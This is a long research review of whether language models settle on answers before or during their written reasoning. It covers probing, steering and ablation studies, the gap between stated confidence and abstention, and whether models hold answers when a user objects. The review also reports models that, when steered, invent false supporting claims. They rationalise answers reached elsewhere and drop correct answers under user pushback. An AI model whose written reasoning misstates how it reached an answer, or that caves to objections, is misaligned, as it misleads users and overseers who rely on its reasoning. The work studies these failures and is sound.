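The two probes have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right with probability $1/K$. The next mention is slightly easier to guess because it is never the right answer here, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would succeed with probability $1/(K-1)$. With five candidates, the levels would be 0.20 and 0.25. The number of candidates varies, so the study averages over puzzles and then compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level:

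$$\Delta = \Bigl[\text{Acc}(\text{next}) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\Bigr] - \Bigl[\text{Acc}(\text{final}) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\Bigr]$$

For Qwen3.5-4B this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70.

| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
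| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

Each number is a median over three training runs, so the gaps don't exactly match the other columns. The logical deduction row is weaker evidence, because it includes positions where the model has already named the right answer.

The final answer becomes readable on DecisionDepth only when the model is about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appears in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy is 0.182, which is chance. It rises to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then falls to 0.389 two tokens after. A high score near the end of a trace may therefore be weak evidence of when the model decided.

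A probe can also score at chance because it is too weak. To check this, the researchers added the right candidate's own vector to the activations and retrained the final-answer probe. Its accuracy was 0.975 with the vector at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength, 0.249 at a thirtieth, and 0.221 with nothing added. The probe can evidently detect a fairly faint signal of this kind, though the model could store its answer in some other form.

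The result undermines earlier studies less than it seems to. The next mention did not mislead the final-answer probe, which scored near chance. The next mention could mislead a probe only if it matched the final answer in much of the training data, and this test excludes such cases by design. In DecisionDepth, there may also be no final answer to read early on. The final-answer probe also finds nothing at the end of the prompt or halfway through the trace, much as Xu and colleagues found on their counting task.

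### When the final answer is easier to read

The same paper reports a counterexample. The researchers had Qwen3-8B reason at length about multiple-choice questions from MMLU and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe that reads the whole trace so far. They again kept only positions where the next option letter mentioned differs from the final answer. Over 467 questions, the next-mention probe beat a constant guess of the most common letter by 0.230, and the final-answer probe beat it by 0.628.

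Several checks suggest that this probe reads the answer the model will give. It beats the constant guess by 0.402 at positions before the trace has mentioned any option letter. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would beat the constant guess by only 0.175. On the 102 questions the model gets wrong, the probe outputs the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent of the time.

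The two scores still can't be used to compare amounts of information. The final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing, so the final answer is easier to predict for a probe that can search the whole text. Even guessing the best single letter for each question would get only 58 per cent of the next mentions right.

The researchers can't say what reverses the order, because the two experiments differ in model, task, positions, probe type and length of reasoning. They tried to separate some of these differences by running two models on both tasks with the same method. The DecisionDepth half failed because the next-mention probes did not learn reliably. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes improved on their training data. A probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent, so these runs are inconclusive.

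On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 0.356 at one layer, though the researchers wrote the rules for this test after a training check failed. If the result holds, Qwen3.5-4B shows both orders, so a difference between models isn't needed to explain the reversal. The main reason is probably the kind of task, because recalled answers also settled much earlier than worked-out ones in other studies. The type of probe and the choice of positions could matter too.

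A probe can also pick up the model's position in the text. Zhang and colleagues used fixed templates, so a probe might estimate the margin partly from how close the model is to the verdict. They trained a small network to split the activations into eight numbers meant to capture the margin and eight meant to capture progress through the template. On the standard prompt, the first set predicted the margin with a correlation of 0.94, and the second predicted it with a correlation of 0.72. The margin signal therefore reflects more than progress, but the two overlap a good deal.

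### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe has a fixed set of outputs, while a language model trained to answer questions about activations can in principle report anything it finds there. Jo used such a model on the car-wash problem, and its output depended heavily on the wording of the question. To check that the method worked at all, Jo gave the reader activations that included the recommendation itself, from 16 runs that ended with walking:

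| Question to the reader | Runs in which it answered "walk" |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

The activations were the same each time. A reader may find nothing because the question is unlike those it was trained on, so each wording needs its own check of this kind.

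The question that worked best offers only two answers, so the reader picks one even when the activations contain neither. On unrelated texts the reader defaulted to "drive", so that answer is almost no evidence of a decision, though "walk" is informative.

The reader might also be repeating nearby words, since the reasoning mentions walking and driving constantly. It still answered "walk" for five of the eight short passages that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". The wider context had more influence. When only "walk" appeared within 25 tokens on either side, the reader answered "walk" 12 times out of 13.

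In five of the six runs that ended with a recommendation to drive, the reader still returned "walk". It can't have been reading the coming recommendation, and what it read was not the model's decision.

### Answers that can be read before any reasoning

The next mention is less of a problem at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took activations from the last token before the reasoning in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a description. For each kind, the researchers used 500 questions to compute the difference between the mean activations before "yes"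 and "no" answers, then tested it on another 500.

The AUROC for predicting the final answer is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers from each combination, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a subtly wrong argument, and checked whether the answer changed. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, ellipsis | Answers changed, wrong argument |
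|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the direction reflects the model's answer and not just the truth. It predicts the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.988, even though Qwen 2.5 1.5B gets only 67 per cent of these questions right. A probe that read the correct answer would mispredict about a third of the model's answers.

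Anachronisms also give the clearest evidence that a readable answer may not be firm. The probe predicts Qwen 2.5 7B's answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, and the model rarely needs the reasoning to reach them. Yet a wrong argument overturns 78 per cent of the correct answers in the sample. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them.

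A linear probe can apparently read an answer poorly even when the model could give that answer without writing out its reasoning. On logical deduction, the AUROC for Qwen 2.5 3B is only 0.69, yet in the ellipsis test the model kept all 50 of its answers without the reasoning. The low AUROC on this task may also arise because models work out the answers as they write, and reasoning does raise the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65 to 90 per cent, but the ellipsis results don't fit this explanation well. They are limited evidence against it, because the sample contains only questions Qwen had answered correctly, which are probably the easier ones, and the words that call for an answer give the model a few more tokens of computation.

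### Does the direction carry over to another prompt?

If a direction represented the decision itself, one might expect it to work however the question is worded. Zhang and colleagues' margin regressions did poorly on the reworded prompt when trained only on the other even-sum prompts, but a regression trained on all three worked well on each.

The most likely explanation for both results is that the activations contain information about the margin for every prompt, but the direction it lies along changes with the wording. Joint training would also have failed if the activations for the reworded prompt lacked this information, and leaving a prompt out would have done little harm if all the prompts shared one direction. Shifting and rescaling the activations to match the other prompts did not restore the correlation, though a more flexible correction might.

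A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence against an early preference. It still matters for using probes in practice, because even new line labels in a template can make their readings unreliable.

### Steering towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues next tested whether their directions affect the answer. They took questions a model had answered correctly and added the direction for the opposite answer to its activations at every token it wrote, with increasing strength. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe direction.

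For every model and task, the probe direction changed more answers than the random vectors did. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random vectors had little effect. In the smaller models, strong random vectors changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing between two options.

The written reasons changed too. In one sports example, a model under steering stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new answer. In another case, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement that limes were the cheapest implausible. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind wrong answers that steering had caused. A random sample of 200 gives an idea of the mix:

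| Reasoning behind the wrong answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| False statements that support the answer | 47 |
| True statements that do not support it | 40 |
| False statements that do not support it either | 108 |
| Apparently sound | 5 |

A second pass by the same classifier agreed on 81.5 per cent of the labels. Invented support accounts for about a quarter of these cases. More than half of the traces went wrong in both ways, and this became more common as the steering grew stronger. Some of the changed answers therefore probably come from general disruption.

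Cox and colleagues cite the cases where the statements are true but the conclusion is wrong as evidence that the direction can affect the answer without going through the written reasons. That seems right, but the effect need not involve an early decision. They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have acted directly on the choice between "yes" and "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer.

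The probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the steering starts only after that token, so the experiment never changes the activation the probe used to predict the answer. It shows that the direction matters while the model is writing. Testing whether the earlier activation itself determines the answer would require changing that activation without steering the later ones.

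In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the same method changed barely more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above 0.9. The model may rely more on its written reasoning than on its early leaning, or the method may be too crude to change its answers.

### Readable but hard to control

Zhang and colleagues' steering changed none of the stated answers. It moved the margin in the intended direction in only 68 per cent of cases, even at its strongest, and reversed the leading answer in 1.6 per cent.

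They also looked for the source of the signal among the model's attention heads, the parallel units in each layer's attention part. The output of the best heads predicted the margin with a correlation of up to 0.97. Yet pushing those heads along a fitted direction moved the margin by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.070 for randomly chosen heads. Both effects are tiny, but they give no evidence that the most readable heads are the ones that control the answer.

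*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* describes an intervention that replaced the activation vector from just before the mention of one candidate answer with the vector from just before the mention of another in the same trace. The model then mentioned the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no intervention.

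So a model can be made to mention a different option and still reach the same conclusion. The change in what it mentions is almost inevitable, since the vector before a word has to contain what the model needs to write it. The unchanged conclusion fits the idea that mentioning an option is different from settling on it, but the experiment was exploratory, and the researchers did not set in advance how small an effect would count as none. A separate attempt to steer the final answer changed it in none of 400 cases, even when the steering was applied right at the answer. This suggests that the method did not work, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

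### Removing the answer's direction

Removing a component that is already in the activations looks like a cleaner test of whether the model relies on it than adding more of it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this with the direction of the answer token, the vector that the model's final step uses to compute that token's score. If $d$ is this direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

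$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

The experiments tested strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 at four layers, from halfway through the network to near its end, and measured how often the final answer switched between right and wrong.

| Model | Task | Largest share of answers that switched | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Competition mathematics | 23% | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Planning (ProsQA) | 38% | 60 |
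| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Planning (ProsQA) | 55% | 20 |

Li and colleagues tried several strengths and reported these shares for whichever had the largest effect. They note that this may overstate the effect of any single setting. The 55 per cent is also just 11 of 20 questions.

"Removal" isn't quite the right word for most of these settings either, because only a strength of 1 tests what happens when the component along the answer direction is missing. If that component is 2, a strength of 1 reduces it to 0, while a strength of 10 turns it into −18, a strong push away from the answer.

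The choice of direction also makes the result harder to interpret, because the model computes the answer token's score by multiplying its last activation vector with this same direction. If the direction is removed near the end, a lower score follows almost directly from the calculation. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect peaks in the late layers. The experiment confirms that the direction matters when the model produces the answer, but it provides little evidence about whether an earlier preference led to that answer.

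The study's measure of commitment has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues apply the model's final step to the activations of intermediate layers, a method known as the logit lens, and count the model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3. By this measure, internal commitment and the written text agree on 61.9 per cent of reasoning steps, where either both have reached the correct answer or neither has. But another answer could still have a probability of nearly 0.7, and a model firmly settled on a wrong answer would count as uncommitted.

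Their experiments on the text give better evidence that some answers are stable. They looked at steps where the probability had stopped changing but still disagreed with the text. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace at such a step than at a random one, perhaps partly because a random cut can come before the model has finished its working.

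### Answers that are available early but settle late

A model can give one answer at one point and a different one later. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, shows this with addition problems and several versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct saved at successive stages of training. On 100 problems with two- or four-digit numbers, an early version answered 99 per cent correctly without any reasoning, and the final version 98 per cent. When Dalton supplied two-thirds of a written solution and then forced an answer, accuracy fell to between 17 and 22 per cent. With the complete solution, it rose to between 89 and 96 per cent.

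Dalton then tracked this pattern in 77 harder problems with four or six digits. Each of three versions of the model wrote a solution, and all three had to answer after every part of every solution. Dalton counted an answer as settled from the first point after which all forced answers were correct. Halfway through the solutions, between 0 and 18.8 per cent of answers had settled, depending on which version wrote the solution and which one answered. The range was 0 to 44.4 per cent after 80 per cent of the text and 40.0 to 84.4 per cent at the end.

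Part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from the interruption itself. If the last line is "7 + 5 = 12, carry the 1", a model made to answer at once may well give a piece of the calculation instead of the total. Dalton makes a similar point and warns against concluding that the model has lost the answer. The measure is also strict, because a single slip resets the settling point and a model that sticks to a wrong total never counts as settled. A settling point based on the model's own final answer could come earlier.

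Ten of the first 100 problems show more directly that a model may not stick to an answer it can already give. On these, both versions could answer correctly without reasoning, but the early version had written a solution that ended in a wrong total. When Dalton supplied that solution up to the final answer, the early version gave the wrong total on all ten problems and the final version on seven. Wrong arguments had a similar effect on the answers about anachronisms.

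Dalton's probes also show how far apart reading and control can be. At the end of the prompt, they predict whether a digit is carried into a given column with an accuracy of 71 to 74 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common case. Dalton then tried three ways to make the model calculate as if the carry were different:

- Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random ones.
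- Swapping a larger learned part of the activations between problems produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for the early version and 12.5 per cent for the final one.
- Replacing the activations of eight whole tokens never produced it in 64 attempts.

A probe can also fail to find an answer that the model is able to give. At the end of the prompt, probes for the digits of the result are right about 23 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 25 per cent a constant guess would achieve, although the model can usually give the whole answer straight away. It may compute each digit only as it writes it. The lack of a signal at one token therefore doesn't show that the model is undecided, just as a strong signal doesn't show that it has decided.

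### What each test can establish

To show convincingly that a model decides early, researchers would first find a position where the next answer mentioned differs from the final answer, and show that a probe predicts the final answer there. They would then change the activations at that position only. If this changed the final answer more often than random changes of the same size did, the early state would influence the outcome. Forcing the model to answer at that position and at later ones would show whether the preference lasts. None of these studies combines all of these steps.

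| Test | What a positive result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The activations contain information that predicts the answer. | The probe may be reading the next mention or another related signal. The model may not use the information, or may still change its answer. |
| Transfer | The same direction predicts the answer under a new wording or on a new task. | The model may still not use it. If transfer fails, the information may lie along a different direction. |
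| Steering | The direction can change the answer, provided that random directions of equal strength change it less often. | The model may not rely on the direction in ordinary use. The push may act on the answer word and not on an earlier preference. |
| Removal | The answer depends on that component at that layer, provided that removing a random component has less effect. | The preference may have formed earlier or later. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. |

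## Readiness to submit an answer or abstain

A model that has settled on an answer may still not be ready to submit it. Kumaran argues that a model's stated confidence is more a sign of this readiness than an estimate of whether the answer is right.

In the first phase of Kumaran's experiment, the model answers a question and then picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", for how likely its answer is to be correct. Some models also give a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model writes A to submit the answer or B to abstain. The standard prompt for this choice includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option. However, every four-option question does have one, because Kumaran built these questions by adding three wrong options to the right one.

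Four models that answered directly (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) were given four-option factual questions from SimpleQA and ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. Four reasoning models were given the same questions and two harder sets. The direct-answer models abstained on 6 to 83 per cent of questions, and always more often after wrong answers than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Abstention therefore depends partly on correctness, or on something correlated with it.

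### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran scores each confidence measure twice on the same answers, once for predicting abstention and once for predicting correctness, and subtracts:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The main comparison is between stated confidence and calibrated token probability, the probability the model gives its chosen option after temperature scaling. The table shows both for SimpleQA, where the model states its confidence as a label.

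| Model | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, abstention | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the gap for stated confidence averages +0.16. The gap for token probabilities is indistinguishable from zero, and averages +0.015 in the direct-answer models. The gap for stated confidence is just as large in reasoning models, where it is positive in 15 of 16 cases. Token probabilities are a poor comparison for reasoning models, because a model near the end of its reasoning has often put almost all the probability on one option.

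A larger gap doesn't mean that a signal predicts abstention better. In GPT-4o, token probabilities predict abstention better than the confidence labels do. The gap for token probabilities is slightly smaller only because they also predict correctness much better.

### Why some gap is expected

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.6 for another 50, of which 30 are right. It submits the first group and withholds the second. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1.0 but correctness with only 0.70, because five of the answers at 0.9 are wrong and 30 of those at 0.6 are right. The gap of 0.30 is almost twice Kumaran's average, although the model only estimates correctness and applies a threshold. The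 gap arises because the model's state fully determines whether it submits an answer, while correctness also depends on the world.

Kumaran recognises this problem and sets out two accounts that would both produce a gap. In both, the model has evidence $z$ that its answer is correct, and it abstains when its confidence $c$ falls below a threshold. In the noisy-estimate account, $c$ is $z$ plus noise. In the separate-part account, $c = z + d$, where $d$ affects the choice but is unrelated to correctness.

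To tell them apart, Kumaran uses the token probability $p$ as a stand-in for $z$, fits a line that predicts stated confidence from it, and keeps what is left over:

$$r = c - (a + b\,p)$$

Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate, this remainder would be noise and would predict neither abstention nor correctness. If stated confidence also had a separate part, the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness. Kumaran also does the reverse, removing from token probability what stated confidence can predict. The table gives the median AUROC for the direct-answer models.

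| What remains of | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

This matches the separate-part account, but the noisy-estimate account can produce the same result if the noise enters $c$ before the model applies its threshold, because the noise then also affects the choice. For example, if two answers have the same evidence, 0.70, and the threshold is 0.75, noise of +0.10 makes the model submit one and noise of −0.10 makes it withhold the other. The remainder is just this noise, yet it predicts both choices. Such noise is mathematically the same as $d$. The test can only rule out noise that arises when the model picks a label and doesn't affect the later choice.

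The remainder shows that stated confidence and abstention share something that token probability lacks. This could be a disposition to commit, or a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model uses for both. For example, a person who overrates their knowledge of films will rate their answers about films highly and submit them quickly, even though they are honestly trying to judge whether they are right. Another possibility is a signal of whether the model has enough information to answer. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses "readiness" for something like this in video models. Its probe detects whether a model has received the part of a video it needs, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 among answers of similar confidence. The probe still works when the model answers wrongly.

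Kumaran puts particular weight on cases where the remainder's AUROC for correctness falls below 0.5, since answers with a higher remainder should be right more often if it contained extra evidence of correctness. But tied ratings can also push the AUROC below 0.5. Gemma 4 gives more than 98 per cent of its MMLU-Pro answers a numeric confidence of 100. For all of these, the remainder $r$ is 100 minus a quantity that rises with token probability, so it ranks them in the opposite order to token probability. The remainder's AUROC for correctness is 0.215, close to 1 minus the 0.79 that token probability achieves. Kumaran flags these ratings as degenerate, but a scale of ten labels also produces many ties, which could explain some of the other values below 0.5. Ties can't explain why the remainder predicts abstention, because they push its AUROC for abstention below 0.5 as well, to 0.18 in this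 case.

The paper's regressions, which include both rating scales and token probability, avoid the problem with ties. They divide the variation that the three measures jointly explain. For correctness, the share that the ratings explain and token probability does not is typically only 2 per cent. For abstention, the better of the two ratings explains a median of 34 per cent on its own. This is stronger evidence than the raw gap provides that the ratings contain something relevant to the choice, but it doesn't identify what that is.

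This extra part varies a lot in size between models. After Kumaran controls for correctness, token probability and question difficulty, Gemma 3's labels keep 80 per cent of their above-chance ability to predict abstention, and GPT-4o's keep 17 per cent.

All of this relies on token probability being a good measure of the model's evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, provide some support from simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two patches has the higher contrast. Among equally difficult images, the model is more likely to be right when the difference between the two answers' logits is larger. As the images get easier, the difference grows for right answers and shrinks for wrong ones, as expected if errors on easy images happen only when noise is just large enough to change the choice. The full pattern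 disappears in complex visual reasoning, so it may not hold for factual questions either.

### Activations just after the answer

Earlier work by the same group suggested where to look for readiness in the activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced Gemma 3's stated confidence to the token immediately after the answer. When they replaced the activation vector at that token after a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Steering at this token worked best in layers 21 to 25, while steering where the model produces the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. The model therefore seems to form its confidence when it finishes the answer, before any request for a rating, and to retrieve it later.

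Kumaran trained two probes at the equivalent position in Gemma 4, using 2,000 SimpleQA answers. The prompt contained the question, the options and the model's answer, with no mention of abstaining.

| Position | Later choice to submit or abstain | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weak evidence for a special readiness state, for the same reason as the raw gap. The second-phase prompt adds the same instructions after every answer, and Gemma always picks its most probable token. Its choice therefore depends only on the question, the options and the answer, which it has already processed by this point. When it chooses, it processes nearly the same text again and recomputes much of the same information. Correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

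It is more useful to compare predictors of the same target, in this case abstention. Stated confidence on both scales and token probability together predict Gemma 4's abstentions with an AUROC of about 0.82, and the probe improves on this by 0.12. Both results are for predicting the model's own choice, so facts outside the model can't explain the difference. The activations must contain information about the choice that the three confidence measures don't fully capture. For predicting correctness, the probe does no better than the three measures combined.

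In Gemma 3, the probes reach 0.95 for the choice and 0.64 for correctness. Kumaran reports an AUROC of 0.65 for predicting Gemma 3's abstentions from the three measures, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that the model's confidence labels alone reach on the same question set.

Kumaran uses the last token of the question as a control and concludes that the signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But this token also comes before the options, so reading the options could explain much of the increase from 0.68 to 0.94. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested a better position in Gemma 3, after the options and just before the answer. A linear probe there explained 39 per cent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variation in token-based confidence. A probe at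 the end of the question explained almost none of either. Much of the model's confidence is evidently in place before it answers, and its readiness may be too.

Kumaran also reports that the answers form two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The clusters contain 84.3 and 15.7 per cent of the answers, close to the 84.7 per cent that Gemma 4 submits and the 15.3 per cent it withholds. They may reflect a near-categorical choice made in advance, but the probe could also have produced them by memorising its training answers. Kumaran projected all 2,000 answers onto one weight vector, and most of them had probably helped to train it. The AUROC of 0.94 comes from held-out answers and doesn't have this problem.

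The decision and correctness directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01, but perpendicular weights don't prove that two signals are independent. The same caveat applies to the accuracy and stated-confidence probes that Miao and Ungar compared.

### Steering the choice

If stated confidence and abstention share a cause in the activations, changing that cause should change whether the model abstains. In an earlier experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 four answer options and a fifth for abstaining, and it abstained on 28 per cent of questions. Steering the activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The accuracy of submitted answers fell from 59.2 per cent at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7 per cent at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if the model had begun to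 submit answers it would otherwise have withheld.

The result depends partly on how the researchers defined the direction. They sorted questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction already reflected the model's preference between answering and abstaining. Their analysis attributes 67 per cent of the effect to changes in confidence, but its measure of confidence also subtracts the probability of abstaining, so higher confidence means less abstention almost by definition.

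The two-phase study avoids this circularity, because its directions come from ratings and token probabilities recorded without any option to abstain. Kumaran took the difference of means between Gemma 4's 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and did the same for token probability. If these two directions are $v_c$ and $v_p$, and $\hat v_p$ is $v_p$ scaled to length 1, the part specific to stated confidence is

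$$v = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_p)\,\hat v_p$$

Both sets contained only correct answers, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran scaled it to 12 per cent of the length of the activation vector at the last token of the second-phase prompt, added it there, and tested the effect on 200 other answers. Pushing towards low confidence increased abstention by more than pushing towards high confidence reduced it, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstains anyway. The part of the direction specific to token probability also changed abstention.

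The steering result is the paper's best evidence that stated confidence is connected to the choice by more than token probability. A gap in AUROC can arise because correctness is hard to predict, but a steering effect can't. Kumaran compares the steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with runs steered along random directions at the same strength. General disruption could increase abstention from a low starting rate, but it should do so whichever way the model is steered, and steering the opposite way reduced abstention. A more serious limitation is that the steering is applied at the token where the model chooses between A and B. The result shows that the direction can affect the choice at that moment, but doesn't test whether the state just after the answer determines the choice.

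Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3, where the directions for stated confidence and token probability have a cosine similarity of about 0.80 and are hard to separate. The evidence that a direction specific to stated confidence affects abstention therefore comes from one model and one set of questions.

### Confidence and the threshold for submitting

Readiness depends on the threshold as well as on confidence. GPT-4o withholds 72 per cent of its SimpleQA answers when the prompt includes a warning that encourages caution, and 35 per cent when it doesn't. Kumaran collected the confidence ratings before the model chose whether to answer and used the same ratings for both prompts, so readiness changed while stated confidence stayed fixed. The ratings still predict which answers the model withholds under either prompt, so they can be used to rank answers by readiness. Judging how ready the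 model is to submit a particular answer also requires information about the situation.

In their earlier paper, Kumaran and colleagues measured the threshold directly by telling GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below $T$ per cent. If $c$ is its calibrated token-based confidence, also in per cent, the instructed threshold at which it abstains half the time is roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.8c - 97.6$$

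When GPT-4o has 80 per cent confidence in its answers, it withholds half of them even if the instruction asks for only 46 per cent confidence. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, after accounting for token probability, although it predicted correctness less well than token probability did.

Other models make the opposite error and answer when they should abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91 per cent for a penalty of 10 and 99 per cent for a penalty of 100. As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost everything, and their stated confidence barely changed. On Humanity's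 Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51 per cent and lost many points at penalties of 10 or more. Its losses almost disappeared when the researchers withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

This doesn't contradict the decision-truth gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A model that withholds only its five least confident answers out of 100 gets a perfect AUROC for abstention, even if it should have withheld 60. The two studies also give models different reasons to abstain, a warning about unanswerable questions in one and a stated penalty in the other.

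*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) extends the work to conversations. Tran finds that stated confidence, answer probability, P(True) and a probe's output often move differently after the same user message. Tran also gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain on trivia questions it had already answered twice. The model abstained on 94 per cent of the questions it had got wrong both times and 62 per cent of those it had got right both times. The paper does not repeat the two-phase test or use steering.

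## Whether a model holds its answer when challenged

A model that readily gives an answer may still drop it as soon as the user objects. Researchers measure its firmness by objecting to its answer and recording what it answers next. The share of answers that change is hard to interpret by itself because it includes both right answers the model gave up and wrong answers it corrected, and a perfectly firm model would keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

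### When a challenge improves accuracy

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counts the two kinds of change separately in four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The model picks an option in a multiple-choice question, and the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Before it has to pick an option again, the model can respond in its own words. Let $a$ be the share of answers that were right at first, $k$ the share of right answers the model abandons, and $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

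$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

which is positive when

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $k = 0.1$, the limit is 0.75. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right would lose 6 right answers and gain 12, while one that gets 90 right would lose 9 and gain 3. The rule is arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it, but it shows why the same objection can raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one. On a set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B had a limit of 74.2 per cent and an initial accuracy of 76.6 per cent. The challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, though a drop that small could be chance.

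Both rates depend on how much the model may write before it answers again:

| Model and questions | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

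Longer replies mainly add corrections. The Qwen models must be working out some of the answers again when they have room to reason. Random switching can't explain the corrections, because a model that always replaced a wrong answer with one of the other three options at random would be right only a third of the time. OLMo-2 never changed an answer when it had to pick an option immediately after the challenge, but with full replies it abandoned 19.7 per cent of its right answers on MMLU. It opened 80 per cent of those replies with a concession, so a concession is weak evidence that the answer will change.

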